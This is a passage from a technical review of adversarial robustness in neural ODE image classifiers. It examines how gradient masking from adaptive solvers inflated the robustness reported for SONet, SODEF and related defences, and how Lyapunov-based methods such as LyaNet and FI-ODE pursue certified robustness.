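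Running PGD for longer gave the first sign that SONet was less robust than it had seemed. When the number of steps rose from 20 to 1,000, SONet's accuracy fell from 61.62% to 24.25%, while the TRADES network's accuracy barely changed. Twenty steps had been enough to find most of the adversarial inputs PGD could find for the TRADES network, but far from enough for SONet.

### How adaptive steps mislead PGD

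Dopri5 sets its step size by computing each step twice, once with fourth-order and once with fifth-order accuracy, and using the difference between the results to estimate the error. If the estimate is within a set tolerance, the solver accepts the step and uses the estimate to choose the length of the next one. Otherwise it rejects the step and retries with a shorter one.

The steps therefore depend on the image. Each PGD iteration changes the image slightly, which slightly changes where the solver places its steps. Huang and colleagues recorded this in a plain neural ODE. At a tolerance of 0.1, the solver covered the interval from 0 to 1 in two steps, and the point between them moved from 0.262 at the first PGD iteration to 0.244 at the thousandth. At a tolerance of 0.001, the first point moved much less, from 0.097 to 0.094, but by the thousandth iteration the solver was taking an additional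 step. The function that PGD tries to maximize therefore changes slightly during the attack. Huang and colleagues proposed that these changes disturb the gradients enough to misdirect the attack.

They tested the idea by changing the solver, this time with a larger residual network as the base. With Dopri5 at a tolerance of 0.1, SOBlock kept 71.20% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 63.20% under 1,000-step PGD. Two other adaptive solvers, Bosh3 and adaptive Heun, gave between 58% and 67% under 20-step PGD. With Euler's method or the fourth-order Runge–Kutta 3/8 rule, both at a fixed step size of 1, accuracy under PGD was 0%. Clean accuracy stayed above 92% with every solver they tried.

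A plain neural ODE without the skew-symmetric structure showed the same pattern. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 42.69% with Dopri5 and 0% with both fixed-step solvers. The stability constraint thus raised PGD accuracy only with the adaptive solver.

The fixed-step results are limited evidence about the flow itself. A single Euler step of size 1 is a residual layer and may follow the differential equation poorly, so the exact flow could in principle be robust even though this approximation is not. The last two attacks in the table avoid this problem because they target the networks with their adaptive solver.

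The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack also uses gradients, but it directly reduces the margin between the true class's score and the highest other score. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) uses no gradients. It compares the scores of randomly perturbed copies of an image to estimate which direction reduces the margin. Under CW, SOBlock's accuracy was 0% and SONet's was 11.20%. Under SPSA, their accuracies were 11.68% and 15.10%. A narrower SONet with 32 channels had 0% accuracy under CW and 2.50% under SPSA.

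The comparison with TRADES shows that SONet's gradients are masked. SPSA is much weaker than PGD against the TRADES network, as expected, since it can only estimate the direction of attack, but it is much stronger than PGD against SONet. Huang and colleagues concluded that the robustness of ODE-based networks comes mainly from gradients obscured by adaptive solvers. The remaining robust accuracy is at most 11% for SONet and zero for SOBlock, far below the TRADES network's 39.77%.

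The role of the tolerance is less certain. With Dopri5, tightening it from 0.1 to 0.001 lowered SOBlock's accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 71.20% to 63.87%, and with the other adaptive solvers the middle tolerance gave the highest accuracy. CW succeeds even though its gradients pass through the same adaptive solver, so the gradients must still carry usable information, and PGD's loss function is probably part of the problem. When a network is confident, the gradient of cross-entropy is tiny, and disturbances from the solver could swamp it while leaving the larger gradient of the score gap usable. Running PGD with CW's loss on the same networks would separate the effect of the loss from that of the solver.

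*Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) interprets adaptive steps in the opposite way. It argues that an adaptive solver limits the error from adversarial noise because it shortens its steps until its two estimates agree. But the solver's tolerance limits how far the computed trajectory of one input can be from its exact trajectory. The attacker exploits the distance between the trajectories of two different inputs, which a perfectly accurate solver would reproduce in full.

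### Solver tolerance as a defence

Carrara and colleagues had noticed the solver's influence in 2019 and treated it as a strength. They trained networks with Dopri5 at a tolerance of 10⁻³, then varied the tolerance at test time, with the attacker using the same value. One network did almost all of its image processing in a single ODE block. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.01, a ten-step PGD attack succeeded on 73% of images at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and 28% at a tolerance of 1, while the error on clean images rose only from 9.1% to 11.3%. They suggested that coarser integration blurs the decision boundary and dampens the perturbation, and they measured smaller gaps between the internal states of clean and attacked images at higher tolerances.

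At ε = 0.03, close to the usual budget, the same attack succeeded on every image at the two tightest solver tolerances and on 81% at the loosest. So an adaptive solver does not always stop PGD, and how much it helps seems to depend on the network.

*Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural ODE Image Classifiers* (Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues, 2022) used a stronger attack, a version of CW that looks for the smallest successful perturbation in the ℓ2 norm, and got different results. When attacker and defender used the same tolerance, CW succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images at every tolerance tested. Loosening the tolerance from 10⁻⁴ to 1 made the perturbations about six times larger on average, which could reflect either real smoothing or a less efficient search. At the tightest tolerance, however, fooling the neural ODE took slightly smaller perturbations than fooling a residual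 network, so the ODE itself gave no advantage. On MNIST the success rate fell from 99.7% to 69.7% as the tolerance rose, but the attack was limited to 100 iterations for each setting of its search.

The defence worked much better when the attacker and defender used different solver tolerances. Of the adversarial CIFAR-10 images that fooled the network at a tolerance of 10⁻³, 66.2% were classified correctly at a tolerance of 1. On MNIST, the best combination recovered 78.3%. This is probably partly because the CW attack stops at the smallest perturbation it can find, which leaves the image only just across the decision boundary, where a slight change in the computation can push it back. An attacker who used the largest permitted perturbation would be harder to defeat this way.

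A fixed tolerance is also easy for an attacker to copy. *Defending Neural ODE Image Classifiers from Adversarial Attacks with Tolerance Randomization* (Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues, 2021) drew tolerances at random and used disagreement between the resulting predictions to detect attacks. Accepting an image only when predictions from 20 draws all agreed kept about 92% of clean CIFAR-10 images and let through 15% of adversarial ones. The attacker knew the network but not the defence. The 2022 paper let the attacker vary the tolerance as well, but only one fixed value at a time. Neither paper tested the obvious adaptive attack on this detector, which optimises one perturbation against many tolerances at once. Carrara and colleagues expected that attack to require a lot of computation.

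### Checks on other neural ODEs

Yan and colleagues used fixed Euler steps, so adaptive steps cannot explain the original TisODE results. Their plain neural ODE still did better than the convolutional network on MNIST and SVHN. They attacked it only with FGSM and PGD, so it is unclear whether that advantage would hold against an attack on the score gap or a gradient-free attack.

Purohit (2023) later compared adaptive and non-adaptive solvers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *Ortho-ODE*. He still assumed that neural ODEs are naturally robust, but he drew on Grönwall's inequality and improved robustness by controlling the Lipschitz constant of f, which Yan and colleagues had set aside as too hard to bound. Croce and colleagues also used stronger attacks to re-evaluate SODEF, the network that Kang and colleagues proposed in place of TisODE.

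De Marinis and colleagues (2025) make the smallest change to the weights that brings the flow within a chosen stability bound. The bound is a property of the differential equation, so it holds even when the gradients used in an attack are unreliable. Such gradients can still inflate the accuracy measured under attack, so that accuracy needs to be checked with a fixed-step solver or a gradient-free attack.

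## SODEF: training each input to sit at a stable equilibrium

TisODE's penalty slows the state down by the end of the flow, but a nearly motionless state won't necessarily return after an attacker displaces it. Kang and colleagues designed SODEF (stable neural ODE for defending against adversarial attacks) to pull the state back. Training places each image's features close to an equilibrium before the flow starts, and shapes the flow there so that small displacements should shrink. The 2021 paper reported large gains on three datasets, but a year later Croce and colleagues showed that on an adversarially trained network the gain disappears under a simple transfer attack.

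SODEF keeps the usual pipeline of feature extractor, ODE block and linear classifier. The ODE block's velocity f is a small, time-independent network of two fully connected layers. The new parts are a linear classifier that stays fixed during training and penalties on f and its Jacobian.

### A classifier fixed in advance

Kang and colleagues use the linear classifier to keep the equilibria of different classes apart. The classifier holds one unit vector per class, and the score for a class is the inner product of its vector with the final state, so training has to steer the final states of each class towards that class's vector. They choose the vectors so that the largest cosine a between any two is as small as possible. A sum of vectors cannot have a negative squared length, which gives the lowest possible value for L classes:

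0 ≤ ‖v₁ + … + v_L‖² ≤ L + L(L − 1)·a, so a ≥ −1/(L − 1).

Vectors with the same angle between every pair reach this bound. That angle is 96.4 degrees for ten classes and 90.6 degrees for 100.

Fixing the classifier seems to matter more than widening the angles between its vectors from 90 degrees to the optimum. Kang and colleagues ran a small CIFAR-10 experiment with the linear flow dz/dt = −CCᵀz, which is asymptotically stable whenever the learned matrix C is invertible. Under PGD, the network's accuracy was 5.6% with a trainable classifier, 24.7% with fixed random vectors at right angles, and 29.2% with the optimal vectors. An ordinary network, with a trainable classifier and no ODE block, reached 2.6%. The low accuracy with the trainable classifier fits the earlier argument that a trained linear layer can undo whatever a linear flow does.

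The optimal vectors without any ODE block already gave 20.5%, so the stable flow added about nine percentage points. Because this flow's only equilibrium is the origin, the experiment does not test whether giving each class its own equilibrium helps.

### The training loss

For N training images, SODEF minimises

(1/N) · Σₖ [ ℓ(Vᵀzₖ(T), yₖ) + α₁‖f(zₖ(0))‖₂ + α₂ · exp(Σᵢ Jᵢᵢ) + α₃ · exp(Σᵢ(Σ_{j≠i}|Jᵢⱼ| − |Jᵢᵢ|)) ].

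Here V holds the class vectors, zₖ(0) and zₖ(T) are the first and last states for image k, yₖ is its label, and J is the Jacobian of f at zₖ(0). The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the speed at the starting state, which is zero at an equilibrium. The third falls as the diagonal entries of J become more negative, and the fourth falls as each diagonal entry outweighs the other entries in its row. If every diagonal entry is negative and outweighs the rest of its row, all the eigenvalues of J have negative real parts. Checking the entries takes less computation than checking the eigenvalues. Kang and colleagues set α₁ to 1 and both α₂ and α₃ to 0.05. They trained the extractor on the classification loss for 30 epochs before training with the full loss for 120 epochs.

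The penalties are weaker than the conditions they represent because they sum over the rows, so a strongly negative row can offset a positive one. For J = diag(−10, 1), the two exponents are −9 and −11 and the weighted penalties total less than 0.00001, but the eigenvalue 1 makes any displacement along the second axis grow. The trained network seems to have avoided this. Kang and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues at the features of images and found that all had negative real parts, whereas a plain neural ODE had many with positive real parts. Negative real parts still permit temporary growth, as in the second linear example.

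Both the penalties and the plots concern the starting states of clean images. An attacked image starts somewhere else, and nothing in the loss controls f there. Kang and colleagues tested displaced starting states directly by applying FGSM to the features instead of the image. At a budget of 0.5, accuracy was zero without an ODE block, 18.5% with a plain neural ODE and 59.9% with SODEF. The flow seems to absorb some displacement of its starting state, at least when it comes from a one-step attack.

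The starting states can also be only approximate equilibria. Kang and colleagues prove that if the features fill even a small open region, no continuous f can make all of them stable equilibria. f would have to be zero throughout the region, so its Jacobian there would also be zero and have no negative eigenvalues. A suitable f exists for a finite training set, but each equilibrium's region of attraction then has to exclude every other equilibrium, including those of images in the same class.

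The paper therefore asks only for a small average speed. It proves that flows exist that satisfy this relaxed condition and have at least one stable equilibrium among the features of each class. In the proof, the flow around the chosen equilibrium z_l of class l is

dz/dt = −β(z − z_l),

with β small enough to keep the speed below the limit. But β is also the rate at which perturbations decay. If the features lie at a distance of about 1 from z_l and the speed limit is 0.01, β can be no larger than about 0.01. A perturbation then shrinks by only 5% in the five units of time that SODEF usually runs. A trained network can get round this by packing the features of each class tightly around one point, but that is work for the extractor and not for the flow.

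### Extractors trained on clean images

In the main experiments Kang and colleagues trained on clean images only and attacked with PGD in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Images and stated budget | No ODE block | Plain neural ODE | TisODE | SODEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 0.31% | 1.56% | 1.82% | 45.25% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 | 3.09% | 3.21% | 3.80% | 55.59% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 0.1 | 2.39% | 3.36% | 6.82% | 22.35% |

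Accuracy on clean images hardly differed between the four networks. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10, in 100 classes.

The PGD attack was crude because each of its 20 steps had size 0.1, which is the whole budget on the two CIFAR datasets. Starting from the clean image, it could only leave a pixel value unchanged or push it to one end of the permitted range. The size of the budget is also unclear. Kang and colleagues rescale CIFAR pixel values by dividing them by about 0.2. They say that AutoAttack was applied before this step, but don't say so for the other attacks. If ε = 0.1 refers to the original pixel values, it is about three times the usual 8/255, but if it refers to the rescaled values, it is only about 5/255 on the original scale. The same doubt applies to their CIFAR-10 comparison of TisODE with a plain neural ODE, described in the previous section.

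A transfer attack gave the first sign that SODEF might be less robust than it appeared. PGD images computed on a residual network without an ODE block lowered SODEF's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 34%, compared with 55.59% for the direct attack. Kang and colleagues acknowledged that gradient masking might be the reason. In an appendix they argued against this explanation, because a direct attack on the linear version of SODEF worked better than two transfer attacks. That result does not carry over to the nonlinear flow, whose gradients vary from state to state. Adaptive solver steps, which Huang and colleagues blamed for SONet's apparent robustness, are probably not the cause here, because SODEF's accuracy under FGSM stayed between 68% and 71% with five different solvers, three of them with fixed steps.

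The highest figures in the paper come from AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On CIFAR-10 they depend heavily on the integration time T:

| T | APGD with cross-entropy | Square Attack | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.59% | 80.30% | 3.34% |
| 6 | 12.59% | 80.62% | 4.52% |
| 7 | 73.05% | 81.30% | 24.22% |
| 8 | 92.41% | 80.86% | 80.16% |
| 10 | 92.67% | 85.55% | 82.81% |

APGD is the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Kang and colleagues interpret the trend as support for their theory, since perturbations near a stable equilibrium have more time to decay when T is larger. But exponential decay alone would not produce such a sudden jump. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did about as well at T = 8 as at T = 6, and from T = 8 onwards it fooled more images than APGD. If the network had become so much harder to fool, Square Attack should have become less effective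 too.

A more likely explanation is that the gradients became useless. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the sensitivity of the final state to the starting state, so a flow that damps perturbations also damps the gradient, until rounding errors exceed it. CIFAR-100 shows the same jump, from 4.33% at T = 6 to 78.80% at T = 8. Croce and colleagues did not test these naturally trained networks, so their study does not show how far a better attack would lower the T = 10 results of 82.81% on CIFAR-10 and 79.10% on CIFAR-100.

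### An adversarially trained extractor

Kang and colleagues also proposed adding SODEF to networks that are already robust. They took a wide residual network trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, removed its final layer, froze the rest and appended a SODEF block with T = 5. They measured the following accuracies under AutoAttack and its component attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | TRADES | TRADES with SODEF |
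|---|---|---|
| None | 85.48% | 85.18% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 56.08% | 70.90% |
| APGD, ratio of score differences | 53.70% | 64.15% |
| FAB | 54.18% | 82.92% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 62.21% |
| Full AutoAttack | 53.69% | 57.76% |

Under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, accuracy rose from 59.42% to 67.75%. The naturally trained SODEF had an accuracy of 3.34% under the same attack, budget and T. The two extractors differ in architecture as well as training, but at this T the robustness clearly came far more from the extractor than from the ODE block.

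The ℓ∞ results also show a common warning sign of gradient masking. Square Attack, the only one of the four component attacks that doesn't use gradients, is the weakest against the TRADES network but the strongest against SODEF. The gradient-based attacks lost their advantage over it when the ODE block was added.

Croce and colleagues therefore computed their attack without the ODE block. Because Kang and colleagues had frozen the extractor, the TRADES network and SODEF compute the same features, so any perturbation that changes the TRADES network's features changes the ODE block's starting state by the same amount. For each of 1,000 images, Croce and colleagues ran APGD on the TRADES network for 100 steps with each of three losses, and counted the image as broken if any of the resulting perturbations fooled SODEF.

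| Norm and budget | TRADES, AutoAttack | SODEF, transferred AutoAttack | SODEF, transferred APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

Kang and colleagues had already tried a transfer attack from the TRADES network, but they used the images that AutoAttack returned. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if the network already misclassifies it or if no perturbation succeeds. On the full test set, it fooled the TRADES network on about 32% of images (85.48% minus 53.69%), so about 68% of the images transferred to SODEF were clean. AutoAttack also doesn't increase the network's confidence in the wrong label once it has found an error, so a slightly different network may still classify the image correctly. The version of APGD that Croce and colleagues used returned the perturbation with the highest loss for every image. Some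 of the perturbations that narrowly failed to fool TRADES were enough to fool SODEF.

The difference between 53.9% and 52.2% is 17 images out of 1,000, too few to show that SODEF makes the network worse. The result does show that the reported four-point gain was not real. The ODE block also doubled classification time. For the images that the network misclassified under attack, the perturbed features either lay outside the correct class's region of attraction or had not moved far enough back toward that class's equilibrium by T = 5.

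### The RobustBench figures

A larger network gave a similar result. The base model, an adversarially trained wide residual network, has a robust accuracy of 66.56% at 8/255. With SODEF attached, robust accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, 65.02% under transferred APGD, and 64.20% when an image counted as broken if either attack succeeded. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, lists both 71.28% and 64.20% for SODEF and ranks it by the lower figure. Accuracy on clean images rose from 92.23% to 93.73% with SODEF, so the block seems to have traded a little robustness for clean accuracy.

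In April 2026, the top RobustBench entry for this threat model was a wide residual network with no ODE block, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy after adversarial training with an additional 300 million synthetic images.

Croce and colleagues thank the developers of all the defences in their evaluation for answering questions. Kang and Zhao later gave the uneven-decay example discussed earlier as part of an argument for conserving energy instead.

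SODEF was one of nine defences in the study that run an iterative computation on each input, and none clearly improved on a network that was already robust. Another of the nine, by Yoon and colleagues, resembles a stable flow applied to the image itself. It adds random noise to the image, moves it in ten steps towards regions that are likely under an energy-based model, and averages the classifier's output over ten such runs. Yoon and colleagues reported 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but their strongest attack computed gradients as if the purification left the image unchanged. Croce and colleagues backpropagated through the purification instead, averaged the gradients over 200 runs to cancel the noise, and measured 33.7%. The classifier alone had 0%, so the purification helped, but it made classification take 176 times as long.

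### ASODE: moving the flow to the image

*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks via Neural Dynamic System* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2022) objects that SODEF depends on its feature extractor. If the extractor maps an attacked image to the features of another class, a stable flow keeps the state at those wrong features. The paper's network, ASODE, therefore applies the ODE to the pixels and puts an ordinary classifier after it. The flow is meant to carry an attacked image back to the clean one.

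They also objected that SODEF's equilibria are only Lyapunov stable, so a perturbation could persist. But SODEF's eigenvalue condition already implies asymptotic stability at an equilibrium.

ASODE lets its velocity depend on time, and a time-varying flow can be unstable even if freezing it at any moment would give a stable one. Li and colleagues prove stability for flows that change slowly enough, and they penalise the rate of change. The other penalties follow SODEF's, but training applies them at every whole unit of time, not only at the start. Another term penalises the distance at time T between each clean training image and random points that started near it.

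The main theorem assumes that every clean image is an asymptotically stable equilibrium, and concludes that attacked images within some unspecified distance δ converge to clean ones. The assumption cannot hold as stated, because Li and colleagues define the set of clean images so that a small ball around each one also consists of clean images. Every point in the ball would then be an equilibrium, and a state that starts at one of them would stay there instead of converging to its neighbour. The SODEF paper had already proved essentially this about features. Training on a finite set of images avoids the contradiction but loses the guarantee for new images.

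Under PGD, ASODE's accuracy was 1.60 percentage points higher than SODEF's on MNIST and 1.76 points higher on CIFAR-10. Added to SODEF's published figures, these gains would put ASODE at about 47% on MNIST and 57% on CIFAR-10. But PGD is not an adaptive attack, and a lead of under two points is small compared with the errors that Croce and colleagues found in SODEF's evaluation. Since ASODE purifies inputs before they reach a classifier, the natural adaptive tests are those that Croce and colleagues used on other purifiers, including perturbations computed on the classifier alone.

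### AROS: detecting unfamiliar inputs

*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2025) applied SODEF's loss to a different task, recognising inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a kind of object absent from that data. The attacker tries to make the detector mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones, or the reverse.

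Their detector, AROS, starts from a wide residual network trained adversarially on the familiar images and then frozen. They fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and sample points from its low-probability regions as artificial foreign examples. An ODE block then learns to separate familiar from foreign features under SODEF's penalties, with the same penalty weights and the same T = 5. SODEF fixes the final layer in advance, but AROS trains it under the constraint that its weight vectors stay at right angles to each other.

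The usual measure for this task is AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random foreign image a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and an attack that reverses every ranking gives 0%. The table shows results at 8/255, along with the best result from eight earlier detectors under each attack.

| Attack | AROS, CIFAR-10 familiar, CIFAR-100 foreign | Best earlier | AROS, CIFAR-100 familiar, CIFAR-10 foreign | Best earlier |
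|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 80.1% | 37.8% | 67.0% | 29.0% |
| AutoAttack | 78.9% | 36.2% | 66.5% | 28.3% |
| Adaptive AutoAttack | 76.4% | 34.8% | 65.2% | 26.7% |

Without an attack, AROS scored 88.2% on the first task and 74.3% on the second, well below the best earlier detector.

Mirzaei and Mathis also turned existing classifiers into detectors of foreign data by using their confidence as the score. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the foreign data, SODEF achieved 61.9% under PGD, ASODE 56.3% and a plain neural ODE 10.6%. SODEF therefore did better than ASODE, which was meant to improve on it, though neither was built for this task.

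Replacing one part of AROS at a time showed how much each contributed on the same task. Under PGD, the score fell from 80.1% to 17.6% with plain cross-entropy in place of the stability loss, to 56.7% with a naturally trained extractor in place of the adversarially trained one, and to 67.3% with an unconstrained final layer. The stability penalties had by far the largest effect, but with SODEF on the TRADES network they had raised the measured accuracy without making the network any harder to fool. The size of their effect therefore does not settle whether AROS is robust.

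The attacks on AROS were better than those in SODEF's main experiments. PGD used ten random starts and followed the gradient of the detector's own score through the extractor, the flow and the final layer. Despite its name, Adaptive AutoAttack is a general-purpose attack and was not designed for AROS. A closer equivalent of the test that removed SODEF's gains would compute the attack without the ODE block. It would perturb an image so that its features at the frozen extractor move towards or away from the nearest class's Gaussian, then pass the image to the full detector.

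Mirzaei and Mathis made one comparison that gradient masking cannot distort. When they added Gaussian noise to the CIFAR images, AROS scored 84.3% on the first task, and no earlier detector scored above 60.4%. But random noise is a much weaker test than a perturbation chosen to cause an error.

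## LyaNet, FI-ODE and Zubov-Net: Lyapunov functions tied to the class label

SODEF's stability penalties don't depend on the label, so a separate classification loss has to make the state settle in the right place. *LyaNet* (Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue, 2022) combines the two by using the classification loss as the energy, so that a state moves towards the correct class as it loses energy. FI-ODE, by some of the same researchers, extended this method to prove robustness for individual images, but only against small perturbations. Zubov-Net uses learned energy functions as the classifier, but its guarantee requires a condition that training cannot meet, and strong attacks remove most of its reported robustness.

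### The classification loss as an energy

LyaNet feeds the image x into the velocity f(η, x, t) at every moment and starts every image from the same state, η(0) = 0, so an attacker who changes the image changes the flow but not its starting point. In the version that resisted attacks best, a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer residual network) processes the image and shapes the velocity, and the state η has one component per class.

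For an image with label y, the energy V_y(η) is the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability that the classifier assigns to y when it reads the state η. LyaNet requires this energy to fall at a rate at least proportional to its size:

∇V_y(η) · f(η, x, t) ≤ −κ · V_y(η), with κ > 0.

The left side is the rate at which the energy changes along a trajectory, so it follows that

V_y(η(t)) ≤ e^(−κt) · V_y(η(0)).

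Suppose there are ten classes and the starting state gives them all equal scores. The energy then starts at ln 10 ≈ 2.30. With κ = 3, it falls to 0.115 or less by t = 1, so the correct class has a probability of at least 89%. Unlike asymptotic stability, this condition bounds the energy at the finite time when the network stops, and it specifies which class the state has to approach.

The training loss measures how far the network violates the condition at a given state and time:

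max{0, ∇V_y(η) · f(η, x, t) + κ · V_y(η)}.

Training averages this over images, states and times. The condition applies to one state at a time, so training does not need to solve the differential equation. It can draw random states from a region around the origin, and Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues found 500 samples enough for a 100-dimensional state. In networks with hundreds of thousands of state components, random samples rarely land near the states the flow visits, so they evaluated a discrete version of the loss along computed trajectories instead.

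### What the robustness theorem requires

LyaNet's Theorem 3 concerns a perturbed image instead of a perturbed starting state, so it covers the network from end to end. If the attacker changes no pixel value by more than ε, the rate of change of the energy rises by at most Lε, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the energy multiplied by that of the velocity with respect to the image. Along the perturbed trajectory,

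dV_y/dt ≤ −κ · V_y + Lε,

and solving this up to t = 1 gives

V_y(η(1)) ≤ e^(−κ) · V_y(η(0)) + (Lε/κ) · (1 − e^(−κ)).

A class with a probability above one half always wins, which corresponds to an energy below ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues call the network δ-stable at an image if it classifies the clean image correctly, satisfies the exponential condition and has e^(−κ) · V_y(η(0)) ≤ δ. The label then survives any perturbation of size ε for which

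δ ≤ ln 2 − (Lε/κ) · (1 − e^(−κ)).

In the ten-class example, δ is 0.115. At ε = 8/255, the inequality holds only if L is at most about 58. A faster flow barely relaxes this requirement, because multiplying f by ten multiplies both κ and L by ten and leaves L/κ unchanged. The only gain is that δ shrinks towards zero, and even then Lε/κ cannot exceed about 0.69. As with the margin, the result depends on how fast the correct class pulls ahead relative to how strongly the image can change the flow.

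Some of the assumptions are easy to check on a trained network. Running the network on a labelled image shows whether the clean prediction is right, and δ can be calculated from the starting energy and κ. A bound on L can be computed from the weights, but for an ordinary ResNet-18 it would probably be far too large to be useful, and the paper gives no value.

The exponential condition is the hardest to check. The proof uses it at the states that the perturbed trajectory visits, so it has to hold throughout the region an attacker could push the state into, not just along the clean trajectory. Training only reduces violations at randomly chosen states, and larger violations may remain between them. The theorem therefore explains how LyaNet could be robust but gives no certified radius for the networks in the experiments.

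### LyaNet's results under attack

Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues trained their models without adversarial images and attacked them with ten steps of PGD. The table converts their error rates into accuracies. FashionMNIST consists of small greyscale images of clothing.

| Images and attack | ResNet-18 | Neural ODE | LyaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, none | 91.83% | 91.34% | 92.10% |
| FashionMNIST, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 15.45% | 22.10% | 53.67% |
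| FashionMNIST, ℓ2, 127/255 | 66.31% | 70.15% | 74.86% |
| CIFAR-10, none | 80.27% | 81.50% | 82.78% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 23.56% | 24.30% | 41.03% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 127/255 | 59.94% | 61.09% | 61.75% |
| CIFAR-100, none | 58.93% | 58.43% | 58.93% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8.92% | 7.23% | 8.92% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2, 127/255 | 16.28% | 18.30% | 18.09% |

LyaNet's advantage is largest under the ℓ∞ attack on the two ten-class datasets. Under the ℓ2 attack, it leads the neural ODE by about five points on FashionMNIST and by less than one on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it does not beat the better of the other two networks under either attack. Two of its three CIFAR-100 figures match the ResNet-18's to two decimal places, so one of the rows may contain a copying error. The version trained along computed trajectories did slightly worse than its conventional counterpart under the ℓ∞ attack on all three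 datasets.

The attack was probably weak. The undefended ResNet-18 kept 23.56% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas the undefended classifier behind the purification defence that Croce and colleagues examined fell to 0%. The ℓ2 figures are even less reliable. The paper gives a single step size of 2/255, and if the ℓ2 attack also used it, ten steps could move an image by at most 20/255, about a sixth of the allowed perturbation.

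LyaNet's flow also drives cross-entropy towards zero, where its gradient vanishes. PGD uses that gradient to find adversarial inputs, so gradient masking could make the network look robust when it isn't. A later comparison, discussed below, supports this suspicion.

### Forward invariance

Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *FI-ODE*, replaced LyaNet's sampled condition with one they could verify. (This is not the Huang who led the SONet study.) They used forward invariance, the property that a trajectory that enters a given set never leaves it. If the set contains exactly the states that give the correct label, any trajectory inside it keeps that label, whatever the stopping time.

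In FI-ODE the state is a list of class probabilities that add up to 1. The energy is

V_y(η) = 1 − (η_y − max_{i≠y} η_i),

or 1 minus the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival. With three classes, the state (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has energy 0.8 if the first class is correct. States with energy below 1 give the correct label, and states with energy exactly 1 are ties for first place between the correct class and a rival. These ties form the decision boundary. Every image starts at the centre, where all classes are equally probable, which is a point on the boundary of every class. The image then has to drive the state into the correct region.

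To show that trajectories never leave this region, it is enough to look at the velocity on its boundary. If the lead of the correct class is growing at every tie, no trajectory can cross from the correct side to the wrong one. To cover perturbed images as well, the growth has to exceed whatever an attacker can take away:

∇V_y(η) · f(η, x) ≤ −ε · L_V · L_f at every η on the boundary.

Here L_V = √2 is the Lipschitz constant of the energy, and L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the velocity with respect to the image. FI-ODE keeps L_f at 1 with orthogonal layers, which preserve distances. So for an ℓ2 budget of 0.141, the correct class's lead must grow at a rate of at least √2 × 0.141 ≈ 0.2 at every tie. This is the Lipschitz-margin formula from the first section, applied to the velocity instead of the final scores.

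### Checking every state on the boundary

Huang and colleagues note that zero training loss on a finite sample does not prove that the condition holds at all of the infinitely many states it covers. Their verification has two parts.

FI-ODE first constructs a grid of tied states whose coordinates are multiples of 1/N, and proves that every state on the boundary lies within 1/N of some grid point in each coordinate. It then bounds the velocity over a small neighbourhood of each grid point. If the bound satisfies the condition in every neighbourhood, the condition holds on the whole boundary. This method requires a bounded state space, so an extra layer adjusts the velocity by the smallest amount that keeps the probabilities non-negative and their sum equal to 1.

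The simpler way to bound the velocity uses Lipschitz constants. With ten classes and N = 40, a state can be √10/40 ≈ 0.08 from its grid point. If the velocity changes no faster than the state, the growth rate of the lead can differ by up to √2 × 0.08 ≈ 0.11 between the state and its grid point. To guarantee a growth rate of 0.2 between grid points, the lead must grow at about 0.31 at each grid point, or about 0.42 with N = 20. On CIFAR-10 this method certified no images at N = 20, 27.40% at N = 30 and 33.46% at N = 40.

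The tighter method uses CROWN, a program that bounds a network's output above and below by linear functions of its input. This method raised the certified share at N = 40 to 42.27% but took 240 seconds instead of 2.8.

The grid limits the method to problems with few classes. Ten classes at N = 40 require 41 million grid points. With 100 classes and the same spacing, there would be more than 10²⁷ points even counting only those where 40 classes each have probability 1/40.

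The certified accuracies for CIFAR-10 below are for an ℓ2 budget of 0.141 (36/255), less than a third of the 0.5 used in many of the attacks described earlier.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE without Lyapunov training | 69.05% | 56.94% | 16.81% |
| LyaNet with limited Lipschitz constant | 73.15% | 64.87% | 41.43% |
| LyaNet with FI-ODE's sampling | 82.83% | 74.81% | 0% |
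| FI-ODE | 78.34% | 67.45% | 42.27% |

Lyapunov training raised certified accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Certified accuracy is a proven lower bound, so gradient masking cannot explain the gain. But the gain depends on limiting the Lipschitz constant. Without that limit, the network had the highest accuracy under attack and no certified images. That network may still be robust, since its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 74.81%. For FI-ODE, the range is 42.27% to 67.45%. FI-ODE's sampling scheme, which concentrates training on the correct region and its boundary, added less than one percentage point to the certified accuracy of the Lipschitz-limited LyaNet.

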